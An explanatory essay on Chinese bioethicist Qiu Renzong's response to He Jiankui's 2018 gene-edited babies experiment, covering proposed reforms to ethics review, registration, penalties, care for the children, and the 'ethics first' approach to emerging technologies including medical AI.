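# Qiu Renzong on governing new technologies after the gene-edited babies case

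## Qiu Renzong and the gene-edited babies of 2018

Qiu Renzong is a Chinese philosopher and bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. He helped found the field of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, in China. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, the first such birth ever reported. Qiu condemned the experiment at once. He then worked with three colleagues, Zhai Xiaomei, Lei Ruipeng and Zhu Wei, on the wider problem of how to govern a new technology, such as genome editing or AI, before anyone knows what harm it can do.

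### Qiu's part in Chinese bioethics

Bioethics is a young field in China. At a conference on the philosophy of medicine in Guangzhou in December 1979, a major report discussed the ethics of life support, assisted reproduction and organ transplants, according to Zhai (2004) in *ABA Country Report for China 2003*. Qiu's book *Bioethics* was published in 1987 and soon sold 50,000 copies. Qiu was the first Chinese scholar to introduce Western bioethical concepts such as brain death and euthanasia, according to the news report *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* (2010).

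The prize in that headline was UNESCO's Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science for 2009, and Qiu was its first winner from China. According to UN News' *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science*, he had by then published over 20 books and nearly 280 articles and had drafted guidelines for researchers and policy-makers. He was 77 and an emeritus fellow of the academy's Institute of Philosophy. He also chaired the academic committee of the Centre for Bioethics at Peking Union Medical College, where Zhai worked.

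Qiu has consistently held that good science requires ethics, even in countries that are still catching up. When China adopted new principles for ethics review in 2007, some researchers wanted to work without constraints until they had caught up with richer countries. Qiu called that both wrong and dangerous, as BioEdge's *Chinese wrestle with bioethics standards* reported. On receiving the UNESCO prize, Qiu said that neglected ethical problems could "even impede healthy development of science and technology".

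### Genome editing and the checks on research

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, and CRISPR-Cas9 is a cheap and fairly easy tool for changing it at a chosen spot. A short strand of RNA guides a protein, Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands there. The cell repairs the cut, often with mistakes. Researchers use that repair to disable a gene or replace it with a new sequence. In a lecture at Waseda University in Tokyo on 3 March 2016, translated into Japanese as *ゲノム編集および生殖系遺伝子改変における倫理的・規制的諸問題*, Qiu compared the genome to a book and CRISPR to a way of inserting, deleting or replacing a single word. The tool often misses its target, though, and sometimes cuts in the wrong place, which geneticists call an off-target effect.

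It makes a large moral difference which cells are edited. Somatic editing changes cells such as a patient's blood or immune cells, and the change ends with that patient. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change can pass to later generations. In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Zou, Li and Tao (2025) use "heritable genome editing" only for cases in which the edited embryo is transferred to a uterus to start a pregnancy, which excludes laboratory work on embryos that will not be implanted.

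Two ordinary safeguards apply to any medical experiment on people. An ethics review committee, also called an institutional review board, must approve the research before it starts. The researchers also need each participant's informed consent, which means the participant freely agrees after the researchers have explained the purpose, risks and alternatives.

### What Qiu thought before the scandal

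Qiu had taken a public position on embryo editing well before He Jiankui's announcement. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou used CRISPR on human embryos to alter the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. An article in the *New York Times* presented the experiment as a sign of a "scientific ethical divide" between China and the West. Zhai and Qiu wrote to the newspaper to deny that there was such a divide. In the Waseda lecture Qiu defended Huang's work on the grounds that it could improve the technique, had no reproductive purpose, and used abnormal embryos that could not have survived. He pointed out that Britain's regulator had just approved embryo editing research too.

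This defence depends on Qiu's view that a human embryo is not a person and that a human being begins at birth. He held that an embryo still has some moral standing, enough that nobody should destroy it without good reason. A reader who gives embryos the full moral standing of persons will not accept the argument, however hopeless the embryos' prospects were.

On general policy, Qiu rejected two opposite approaches. The proactionary approach lets scientists develop a technology until somebody shows that its risks exceed its benefits. Qiu thought this reasonable for familiar technologies but wrong for genome editing, because nobody can list the possible outcomes or their odds, people disagree about what those outcomes would mean, and the technology may upend existing ways of life. The precautionary approach forbids development until somebody proves the technology harmless, which nobody could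 do without research. Qiu instead proposed going forward energetically but carefully, from basic research to animal studies, clinical trials and finally ordinary medical use, with strict review of the evidence before each step.

Doctors in China had recently skipped the stages with stem cells. From 2005, some 400 to 500 hospitals sold unproven "stem cell therapy" to a huge number of patients, who suffered physical, mental and financial harm. The authorities eventually banned the practice, but Qiu complained that they never seriously investigated who was responsible.

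Applied to human beings, the staged approach gave four different answers:

- Basic and preclinical research should come first, including research on embryos in the laboratory.
- Doctors may use somatic editing to treat disease, under the usual review and consent. Qiu's example was Layla Richards, a one-year-old in London with leukaemia, whose doctors gave her edited immune cells from a donor after every other treatment had failed.
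- Nobody should use heritable editing for now.
- Nobody should consider enhancement, the use of editing to give people capacities beyond the human norm, for now.

The bar on heritable editing was provisional. Qiu gave little weight to the usual objections to it. He answered the complaint that future children cannot consent by saying in the lecture that doctors already treat babies without their consent, and may presume that people would agree to escape a genetic disease. Sparing descendants such a disease would justify heritable editing in principle if the method were safe and effective, but it was not yet either. Qiu also cited two pioneers of gene therapy, who wanted somatic treatment proven in patients, reliable animal models, and wide social approval before anyone tried heritable editing.

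In the lecture, Qiu divided enhancement into medical and non-medical kinds. An example of the medical kind was a genome altered to resist HIV.

### The experiment

He Jiankui had trained in physics, moved into genetics in the United States, and taken a post at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He also owned or held large stakes in several gene companies. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein on immune cells that HIV uses to enter them. A version of the gene that is missing 32 base pairs of DNA increases resistance to infection. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and told the Hong Kong summit that the work would help millions of children at risk of the virus, as Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scientist Defends First Gene-Edited Babies* (2018) reported.

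The medical case for this was very weak. Washing the father's sperm before in vitro fertilisation already prevents him from passing on the virus, and He's team did wash it. Editing could add only resistance to infections the children might meet later in life, and even that apparently failed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Making sense of it all* that neither twin had the intended deletion and that the procedure caused off-target changes in their genomes. Jing-Bao Nie and Alexander Cheung write in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 3* that the girls carried novel mutations that nobody had shown to block HIV, and that the desired version of CCR5 may raise the risk from other infections such as West Nile virus.

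The consent process was also inadequate, because the form described the project as AIDS vaccine research and the team did not tell the couples that safer methods would protect a child from the father's infection.

He Jiankui announced the twins on YouTube on 25 November 2018. Three days later he told the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, in Hong Kong, that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Qiu had spoken before him at the same meeting. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese expert in bioethics slams mainland scientist He Jiankui*, Qiu said that He's reported work had "the least degree of ethical justifiability and acceptability" and that editing genes to prevent HIV was like "using a cannon to shoot a bird". In his slides, *Ethical and Governance Challenges Raised by Human Genome Editing* (Qiu, 2018), Qiu classed the experiment as enhancement,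 in line with the 2016 lecture. Qiu also argued there that the ethics approval was void, because it came from a hospital whose committee belonged neither to He's university nor to the institution where He did the editing.

According to the same slides, some Chinese bioethicists had worried about something like this. A national bioethics conference in Shanghai on 16 to 18 November, about a week before the news broke, held a panel on whether genome editing in mainland China would become as unruly as the stem cell trade. Qiu still considered preventing inherited disease a goal worth pursuing, and mentioned an estimated 47 million carriers of thalassaemia in China.

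On 21 January 2019 the state news agency Xinhua published the preliminary findings of investigators in Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen. They found that He Jiankui had secretly organised a team from June 2016, three months after Qiu's lecture, and used forged ethics review papers to recruit eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team sent healthy people to take blood tests in their place. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for illegal medical practice. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

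The court disclosed very little else. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the public had to learn of the sentence from Xinhua, in ambiguous language.

### Rules without force

He Jiankui's project violated existing rules. The health ministry's 2003 technical norms on assisted reproduction prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm, zygotes and embryos for reproductive purposes, and Qiu had quoted that clause at Waseda. The science and health ministries' joint ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cell research also forbade implanting embryos used for research.

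These documents lacked a serious penalty. They were administrative rules, below the level of law, and Zou and colleagues write that violations often led to no more than a warning or a notice of criticism. Prosecutors therefore had to rely on the general offence of practising medicine without a qualification. In The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno point out that a conviction would have been doubtful if He and his team had been licensed medical providers, because malpractice required proof of death or grave harm to a patient, and harm from an edited embryo may take many years to appear. China has since rewritten parts of this law.

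Oversight inside institutions was patchy as well. In 2018 the China Association for Science and Technology surveyed 324 institutions and asked, among other things, whether they had a body for ethics regulation. Zhang (2019), in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say*, gives the results:

| Type of institution | Share with an ethics body |
|---|---|
| Medical and health institutions | 87.5% |
| Universities | 17.6% |
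| Research institutes | 5.4% |
| Companies | 1% |

He Jiankui worked at a university and ran companies, and the system covered both thinly. The high figure for hospitals does not measure how good their committees were. Zhai told Zhang that many boards consisted of scholars with no professional training in bioethics. Fifteen years earlier, Zhai had written that some Chinese committees reviewed only the science of a project and that nobody inspected them. Even a competent committee cannot stop a researcher who forges its approval unless somebody outside the project checks the papers.

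### The exchange with Jing-Bao Nie

The first substantial argument over causes took place on the online forum of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. In *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure*, Nie (2018), a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, asked "Why him?" and "Why China?" Nie found the affair unsurprising. He Jiankui's university had recruited him under a city talent scheme, central and local governments had funded him, and the *People's Daily* website had celebrated the twins as a Chinese milestone before removing the story. In Nie's view, an authoritarian and nationalistic way of running science had created "a fertile environment" for unethical world firsts, in which people treated ethics as secondary.

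Nie and Pickering (2018), in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2*, rejected the idea that Chinese people have different morals, pointing to the 122 Chinese scientists who condemned the experiment almost immediately. Even among the 36,352 respondents to a poll beneath the admiring *People's Daily* report, only about a quarter supported the experiment.

Zhai, Lei, Zhu and Qiu replied in February 2019 with *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*. They agreed that He had seriously violated both international norms and Chinese rules, and that there is no ethical divide between China and the West. They also found the Guangdong investigation inadequate. The investigators did not mention in their published findings that the consent was invalid, although He had made the couples sign a confidentiality agreement and promised each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000. The investigators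 also did not explain how He had obtained a rare promotional appearance on state television. The four bioethicists asked whether an interest group in central or local government had backed him.

The four stayed close to Qiu's earlier position on the ethics of editing itself. They wanted a moratorium on heritable editing for reproduction, in China and elsewhere, and criticised Chinese scientific societies for rejecting it outright. They had softened slightly on enhancement, which Qiu's lecture had called unjustifiable, and now declined to rule it out categorically where there were medical reasons.

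They disagreed with Nie about the role of China's political system, writing that a causal link between it and He's conduct was "not straightforward". They pointed out that Chinese scientists had just landed a probe on the far side of the Moon without breaking any rules, while democratic South Korea had produced Woo Suk Hwang, who fabricated stem cell data and obtained human eggs unethically. These examples show that authoritarian rule does not always lead to scandal and that scandals happen without it. They do not rebut Nie's weaker claim that China's system nourished and rewarded this kind of ambition, and the Moon landing has little bearing on that claim.

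The four still conceded much of Nie's argument. Like him, they looked well beyond one man. They blamed an international scientific culture that prizes sensational results and being first, a Chinese policy that encouraged university scientists to run businesses and share the profits with their universities without sufficient oversight, and hospitals that promoted doctors for publishing in English-language journals. But Nie traced the trouble to the political model of Chinese science, while Qiu and the other three named particular policies that officials could change without changing that model.

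## The 2019 proposals for review, registration, penalties and care of the children

In May 2019 Lei, Zhai, Zhu and Qiu published a plan for reform, "Reboot ethics governance in China", as a comment in *Nature*. Wang (2019) summarized it for Lei's university in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, Cohen reported on it for *Science* in *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation*, and Scientific American described it in an editorial, *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told Cohen that the comment was "courageous" and raised things others in China had not said.

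### What the comment blamed

Qiu and his co-authors put much of the blame on how Chinese science rewarded researchers. Those who could claim to be first, in Asia or in the world, did disproportionately well in peer review, hiring and funding. They thought that the pursuit of fame and fortune was crowding out "a genuine desire for discovery", and that new methods were sometimes used on patients without solid basic research. The Chinese phrase for this attitude is *jigong jinli*, which Scientific American explains as a drive for "quick successes and short-term gains".

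The four had said some of this in their February reply to Nie, but their criticism of the ministries was new. Several ministries shared oversight of research, and in the comment the four called the system "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance". They wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to take charge. They also complained that eugenic thinking, the idea that society should improve its hereditary stock, persisted among a small proportion of Chinese scholars.

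In a panel discussion that Jia (2020) recorded in *Research ethics*, Qiu recalled being invited to help draft the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology. Some policymakers said then that it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. Others saw strict rules abroad as an opportunity for China to move faster under looser rules of its own. Qiu also wanted the government to revoke policies that only encourage scientists to make money.

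### The six recommendations

Wang's university summary gives the recommendations in order, and the press reports add details.

1. Government departments should write ethical norms and provisional rules before anyone develops or applies techniques such as gene editing, stem cells and mitochondrial transfer, which replaces faulty energy-producing structures in an egg. Scientists and bioethicists should help with the drafting. Offenders should face severe penalties, including disqualification from research, as Wang Xiaodong (2019), in *Bioethics experts call for more oversight*, reported.
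2. A national body should register clinical trials of these techniques. Before a trial began, researchers would have to pass ethics review and file the protocol, the approval and the names of all participating scientists and institutions. The public could read the entries.
3. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, should monitor every gene-editing centre and IVF clinic, public or private. It would check how trials were progressing, whether a committee had approved them, and whether participants had given informed consent.
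4. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences should supply institutions with the current rules, proper consent procedures and news of each field. People thinking of joining an experiment could use the same source, and researchers could recognise illegal work sooner.
5. The government should pay for much more training in bioethics, for students and researchers and also for journalists who cover science. In the 2018 survey that Zhang reported, nearly 90% of 12,332 scientists called unethical practices deeply harmful, but less than a quarter said they always considered ethics when designing an experiment.
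6. The government should prevent discrimination against disabled people, whom a few scholars had labelled "dysgenic". The authors considered this a necessary condition for allowing gene editing to develop at all.

Qiu and his co-authors also listed 11 conditions for the clinical use of heritable editing, according to Zou and colleagues, including continuous reassessment of its risks and benefits. They held that scientists and doctors in a society without adequate regulation are not qualified to attempt it. Their comment judged China's regulation inadequate, so this standard ruled out China in 2019.

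### Review at three levels

Qiu, Lei and Zhai proposed more detailed procedures that summer in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A scientist working with an emerging biotechnology would need approval from the institution's ethics review committee, then a provincial or municipal committee, and finally a national one. They wanted separate rules for each technology because the dangers differ. Xenotransplantation (putting animal organs into people), for example, poses different dangers from gene editing.

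Zhai described a more selective version, risk-based tiered review, in Jia's panel. China had left approval entirely to institutional committees. Low-risk studies would stay with those committees, while medium-risk and high-risk studies would also need approval from a provincial or municipal committee, or even a ministry's. This is easier to run than sending every project through three levels. Huang Yu, a medical geneticist at Peking University, told Zhang that ethics review was already slow and expensive and that research teams with small budgets typically paid for it. Zhai said in the same article that scientists had debated tiered review for some time without reaching consensus.

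Lei later proposed a model based on Japan's review system. In Japan, an institutional committee reviews ordinary research on its own, but the national government must also confirm high-risk plans, such as gene editing or work on human embryos. In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) suggested that China keep a list of high-risk research, update it as the science changed, and require both regional review and national confirmation for anything on it.

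### Penalties, publication and self-regulation

In the Issues essay, Qiu, Lei and Zhai welcomed the health commission's draft regulations of February 2019. The draft proposed the penalties that the older rules lacked: warnings, fines, temporary bans on research or practice, suspended licences, and prosecution for criminal conduct.

After He Jiankui's trial that December, Lei and Qiu called it "ridiculous" that the court had to reduce the scandal to unlicensed medical practice. The health commission banned He for life from assisted reproduction, and the science ministry barred him from public research funding. The funding ban would not stop a scientist with private backers. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), investigators had found that He raised the funds for the experiment himself.

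The essay also asked scientists to publish early results, including negative ones. He Jiankui claimed to have done countless animal experiments but never published them. If he had, according to the essay, other scientists would have known to watch where his work was going.

They considered self-regulation "necessary but not sufficient" because researchers concentrate on innovation, seldom have expertise in its social and ethical consequences, and deceive themselves as readily as anyone when fame and money are at stake. They argued that the state therefore had to regulate from above, but they also wanted oversight from the research community below, along with humanities scholars, political leaders and "public stakeholders".

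Two replies in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Expanding the CRISPR Conversation* questioned that last phrase. A retired professor at Albert Einstein College of Medicine asked whether it covered ordinary citizens, and argued that it should. She also wanted people with conflicts of interest kept off oversight bodies, because she thought disclosure was too weak a remedy. Scholars at Dalian University of Technology and Renmin University said that the essay gave "only a narrow, elite view". They pointed to White Birch Forest, an AIDS charity that had introduced 50 people to He Jiankui. As far as they could tell, nobody had made a serious effort to ask the charity or its clients what they thought. This is also a fair criticism of the six recommendations, which say a lot about experts and officials but very little about the people He recruited.

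### Would these safeguards have stopped He Jiankui?

He Jiankui's project is a hard test for these proposals because he lied at almost every point where somebody might have refused him. He forged the ethics papers through other parties, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that the hospital named on the papers denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were fake. The same article says he probably hid what he was doing from many of the IVF technicians and obstetricians.

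| Safeguard | Likely effect on the project | Does it depend on an honest researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for gene editing | Little, since the 2003 norms already prohibited the work | Yes |
| Provincial and national approval | Refusal, if He had applied | Yes, unless clinics demand proof of approval |
| Public registry | None if it only stores what researchers send | Yes, unless somebody verifies the entries |
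| Inspection of clinics and laboratories | The best chance of discovery | No |
| Heavier penalties | Uncertain for He, greater for his helpers | No, but they need a real chance of detection |
| Early publication | A warning to other scientists | Yes |
| Ethics training | More colleagues able to recognise the violation | No, but a colleague must see the work and object |

The registry is the clearest case because He Jiankui used one. In The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, Joy Zhang and Lei write that he submitted a record of his CRISPR research to China's database and that no authority reviewed it. They distinguish recording (*bei'an*), where a researcher only files information, from registration, where an official must review and approve it. A registrar who telephoned the hospital before any embryo transfer could have discovered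 the forgery. The *Nature* comment asked for strict controls on entry as well as a public list, and the list would have been useless in this case without those controls.

Li Zhenzhen, a science ethics expert at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a much bolder claim for tiered review. Li told Zhang that if it had existed, the experiment "would not have happened in the first place", because national authorities would almost certainly have refused it. They surely would have refused if He Jiankui had asked them, but he had no lawful route to approval under the old system either, and he got round that with a forged certificate. Two more committees would add two chances to reject an honest researcher's proposal, but a dishonest researcher could avoid them too.

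A better argument for tiered review is that it makes forged certificates harder to use. If every clinic knows that embryo editing needs national approval, staff can reject a certificate from a local hospital and check a national one by calling a single office. This would have considerably raised the odds of catching He Jiankui. It still fails if staff believe they are providing ordinary IVF, because then they have no reason to ask for a certificate.

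Inspection, the third recommendation, is the only safeguard on the list that can start without any action by the researcher or his colleagues. An inspector visiting during the 20 months of the experiment could have contacted the committee named on the approval, or asked why fertility patients were signing consent forms for AIDS vaccine research. A quick look at the medical files would have revealed nothing, because healthy stand-ins had taken the blood tests. The effectiveness of inspection therefore depends heavily on how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they investigate. Qiu also wanted better supervision of military hospitals, and Zhai agreed.

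Penalties are harder to judge. He Jiankui announced the births himself, which suggests that he expected praise rather than prison. A credible threat of criminal charges might have been a stronger deterrent to the embryologists and doctors whose help he needed, because they were risking their careers for less glory.

Some people knew about the trial. Liao and colleagues write that Michael Deem, He's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, was present when He explained it to couples, and that Stephen Quake, He's postdoctoral supervisor, was aware of it and did not intervene. Ryan Ferrell, a consultant who joined the team in August 2018, tried to slow the work and stopped one implantation attempt, according to *The Ethics of Protecting 'CRISPR Babies'* (2022), the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's report of an international roundtable. The fourth recommendation would have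 helped such people recognise a violation, but none of the six, as Wang summarises them, gives them a protected way to report it.

Di Zhang of Peking Union Medical College suggested at that roundtable that China should change its rules barring couples with HIV from assisted reproduction. Couples were drawn to He's experiment partly because of those rules. Di Zhang said the rules made sense when officials wrote them some 20 years earlier, but the treatment had since become safe for these couples. If they could have had it legally, they would have had much less to gain from He's experiment.

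### Qiu's demand for a fuller inquiry

The comment also called for a more extensive investigation of the affair, with internationally renowned gene-editing experts assessing He's data. When Cohen asked about this by email, Qiu replied that he saw no sign of any further inquiry under way. Government think tanks had twice invited him to advise on the case, and he had told them to investigate everyone who might be involved: officials, He's colleagues, his collaborators in China and the United States, and staff at the IVF clinics. Qiu wrote that He "could not be the only person responsible for the incident".

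Qiu wanted independent experts to run the investigation and wanted the findings made public. China seemed to have no rules on whether or how to publish such findings, so he proposed also using the new registry to publish them. Nobody had disclosed who sat on the Guangdong team or what procedures it followed.

Cohen then asked whether Qiu was confident that a government-led investigation would report openly if it found that officials had supported He. Qiu replied that he was "not in a position to answer this question", but said he did not believe the government as such was involved. Qiu knew officials at the health commission, thought they were honest, and said they had often accepted his group's suggestions on regulations. However, he could not rule out that some officials at other levels were involved.

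The refusal is understandable, but it shows the plan's weak point. Almost every recommendation gives more power to the state, and Qiu's influence came from advising the state. Yet he suspected that some officials might have helped He, and he could not say whether the state would report honestly on them. The one proposal that addressed this problem was an independent inquiry, which Qiu thought possible only "if China realizes the gravity of the matter". In 2023 Joy Zhang and Lei wrote that the details of He's sentence and the restrictions on his research were still not public.

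### The duty to the children

Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) confirmed that the second pregnancy had produced a third child. The public knows the twins as Lulu and Nana and the third girl as Amy. In January 2019, officials had promised medical observation and regular visits, and the *Nature* comment set out a plan for monitoring the twins' health throughout their lives.

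Three years later, Qiu thought the question of how to care for the girls was still unanswered. In early 2022, he and Lei sent a proposal to the health commission and the ministries of science and education, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Scientists call for China to protect world's first gene-edited babies*. Qiu and Lei classed the girls as a vulnerable group who could not defend their own interests and asked for a publicly supported centre to look after them. Doctors would regularly examine their whole genomes and treat any disease the editing had caused.

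According to Global Times, the proposals also called for the parents, with help from genetics professionals, to tell the girls at 18 that He had edited their genomes. If the girls later became pregnant and consented, doctors would test their early embryos for abnormalities. The centre would have its own fund, and the government would protect the girls and their descendants from discrimination.

Lei and Qiu wanted He to bear the main financial, moral and legal responsibility for the children's health, according to BioNews' *Jailed scientist Dr He Jiankui should be made responsible for children*. He had promised to cover their health insurance for 18 years, and when insurers refused the twins because they were premature, he paid. The proposal also assigned responsibility to his former university, the government and the parents. Including the parents is odd because Lei and Qiu had argued since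 2019 that He never obtained their valid consent.

Mallapaty (2022) reported in *How to protect the first 'CRISPR babies' prompts ethical debate* that researchers outside China welcomed the discussion, but that many feared the plan meant unnecessary surveillance. Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, an emeritus professor in Munich, wanted to avoid disturbing the girls' normal development and to postpone further experiments until they could decide for themselves. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist, preferred a few dedicated clinicians to a research centre because she thought doctors would be more likely to put the girls' interests above those of science and to protect their privacy.

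Qiu answered that editing was an immature technique with many off-target effects, which the girls could pass on to their own children. He asked Global Times how anyone could detect the damage without surveillance. His argument justifies some testing, but it doesn't show that the girls need repeated sequencing throughout their lives or an institution dedicated to them.

Participants in the March 2022 roundtable discussed this at length. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at Edinburgh, pointed out that naturally conceived babies also carry mutations and that nobody puts them under surveillance. She thought the plan risked creating the discrimination it was meant to prevent. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University worried that the girls, who had already served to demonstrate a technology, would now serve to demonstrate ethical responsibility. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist at the Francis Crick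 Institute in London, supported careful and subtle monitoring but wanted the girls treated like any other children. Ferrell, who knew something of the families' concerns, said the families wanted a compassionate and independent medical team. Given the stigma of HIV, they had reason to fear even routine doctor's visits.

Lei replied that the girls faced "unknown unknowns" and that the damage might be severe but hard to detect with current technology. The difficulty of detection partly weakens the case for the proposal, since regular sequencing is of limited use if it cannot find the damage or doctors cannot interpret the results. Her reply was more convincing when she called the draft a preliminary attempt to start a conversation and said that the views of the girls and their families should always count. She said special protection was meant to give them a fair chance of a good life and did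 not deny that they were equals. The participants still rejected the idea that an edited genome was in itself a reason for special treatment, and Di Zhang believed that many Chinese bioethicists would side with Chan and Hurlbut.

Qiu did not change his position on monitoring. That March he told the South China Morning Post, in *'We should be prepared'*, that more edited children might be born, legally or not, and that governments needed a policy for them. In July he was still calling for a centre "to perform surveillance" and to treat the girls when they fell ill, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The gene edited CRISPR twins are growing up* (2022).

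Lei gave the duty a broader basis. In 2023, she, Liao and colleagues called for special protection and healthcare for all victims of "ethics dumping", the practice of moving research to a country with weaker oversight. Their other cases include 72 schoolchildren in Hunan. A researcher from an American university fed them genetically modified rice without their parents' informed consent, and each child eventually received 80,000 yuan. On this view, society owes Lulu, Nana and Amy care because researchers wronged them, whatever their genomes turn out to contain.

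## Applying the lesson to AI and other new technologies

Qiu and his colleagues thought the problems behind the He Jiankui affair extended beyond gene editing. In their 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Qiu, Lei and Zhai argued that China had regulated gene editing as if it were well understood, when many of its indirect effects were unknown. They also wanted careful scrutiny of stem cells, mitochondrial transfer, xenotransplantation, nanomedicine, synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or biological parts) and the use of AI in medicine. Their general remedy was *lunli xianxing*, or ethics first, which means that ethical inquiry and provisional rules come before anyone tries a technology. According to Lei Ruipeng's staff profile at UESTC, a university in Chengdu, the *Nature* comment of May 2019 introduced the idea, although Qiu's 2016 lecture at Waseda had already contained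 much of it.

### Three features of an emerging technology

The argument starts from three features of "emerging" technologies. First, their possible benefits and harms are extraordinary, and some fall on later generations. Synthetic biology, for example, could help produce food, fuel and medicines, but could also produce a virus that resists vaccines and kills on the scale of the 1918 influenza. Second, their consequences are highly uncertain. Third, they raise ethical problems that nobody has faced before.

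So many interdependent factors influence human development that scientists cannot easily tell whether editing an embryo has changed other genes, and it is almost impossible to know how the edit affects the embryo's development. Even experiments on people might not settle the matter. If Lulu and Nana never catch HIV, their doctors still won't know whether the edit protected them, because most people never catch it. The doctors also won't know whether the edit made the girls more vulnerable to other infections, or how it will affect their children. Qiu, Lei and Zhai concluded that nobody could make a reliable risk-benefit assessment of embryo editing. Parents could not give valid informed consent either, because nobody had the information they would need.

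### The case for the proactionary principle

The essay criticized the proactionary principle of Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who wants people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More offered it as a replacement for the precautionary principle. A July 2005 version with the same title begins with the claim that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, "even critical", to humanity. More asks decision-makers to use an open process based on science, to count the losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as direct effects, and to choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the impact.

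Qiu, Lei and Zhai call More's principle a "very permissive approach", which is a little unfair. The harms of delay are real and easy to overlook. If a patient dies of a disease that a delayed treatment would have cured, no accident report records the death and no official has to answer for it. Layla Richards, the child with leukaemia whose treatment Qiu had defended in 2016, might have died if her doctors had needed to wait for a full inquiry into gene editing. More could also condemn He Jiankui's experiment by his own criteria, because sperm washing already protected the twins from their father's virus, so a ban on editing them would have prevented a serious risk and given up almost no benefit.

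As Qiu had argued at Waseda, the principle is hard to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. Regulators cannot make a measure proportionate to a risk they cannot estimate, so only More's presumption in favour of freedom remains. That presumption is tolerable for a new drug of a familiar type, because doctors can stop giving it. But a mistaken heritable edit harms a child who had no part in the decision and who may pass the edit on. Uncertainty about irreversible harm is what counts against More's position. Great potential harm alone does not defeat it, because great potential benefit is an equally good reason to hurry. Qiu, Lei and Zhai do not include irreversibility in their list of features, but their best examples depend on it.

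More's supporters can fairly reply that if experiments on people would leave the effects of an edit unclear, a committee that deliberates before any experiment will know even less.

### How ethics first works

Under the "ethics first" approach, scientists, ethicists and officials investigate a technology and debate its ethics thoroughly, then write tentative regulations. A researcher who wants to start a project must apply to the institution's ethics review committee and to the higher committees described earlier. As knowledge and experience grow, the regulators revise the rules.

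Because the rules are tentative, regulators can write them without knowing everything, which partly answers the objection about ignorance. Moving in stages, as Qiu proposed earlier, provides the evidence for each revision. But the essay doesn't explain how much inquiry is enough or who decides when it is over. An official who dislikes a technology could keep asking for more debate, turning the provisional rule into the kind of precautionary ban that Qiu rejected.

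He Jiankui's case is also an odd basis for this principle, because what he did had been banned in China since 2003. Qiu's argument in the panel discussion that Jia recorded has the same problem. Asked about weak enforcement, Qiu said that the health ministry had detailed rules on ethics review, but that nobody enforced them effectively and some people avoided them for their own benefit. Qiu then concluded that for any new technology "you have first to make the rules". That does not follow, because rules that people ignore are a reason for better enforcement. The stem cell trade, which went on for years before the authorities banned it, is much better evidence for ethics first.

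### AI in the essay and in Qiu's other work

Qiu, Lei and Zhai discuss AI only briefly in the essay, listing its medical use among the technologies that need scrutiny and using it to illustrate new ethical problems. Programs that search medical data for patterns can help doctors diagnose disease earlier and help health officials track outbreaks and distribute resources. But the data often sort people by race, gender or income, and predictions based on them can incorporate racist or sexist assumptions. A few months before Covid-19 appeared, they added that past behaviour may be a poor guide to what people will do in an unprecedented event such as a viral epidemic.

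Neither problem is new. Insurers drew unfair conclusions from group statistics long before AI, and forecasters have always struggled with events unlike any in their records. AI makes such errors more widespread and harder to see, because one faulty program can affect patients in thousands of hospitals whose doctors cannot inspect how it reaches its results.

Qiu and his co-authors called for separate rules for each technology and planned to draft recommendations for genome editing, stem cells and regenerative medicine, xenotransplantation, synthetic biology and nanomedicine. They did not name AI, though they introduced the list with "including" and may have had other fields in mind. The omission is important because, on their premise that every technology needs its own inquiry, an inquiry into gene editing cannot supply the rules for AI and can only suggest that somebody should do the same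 work for it.

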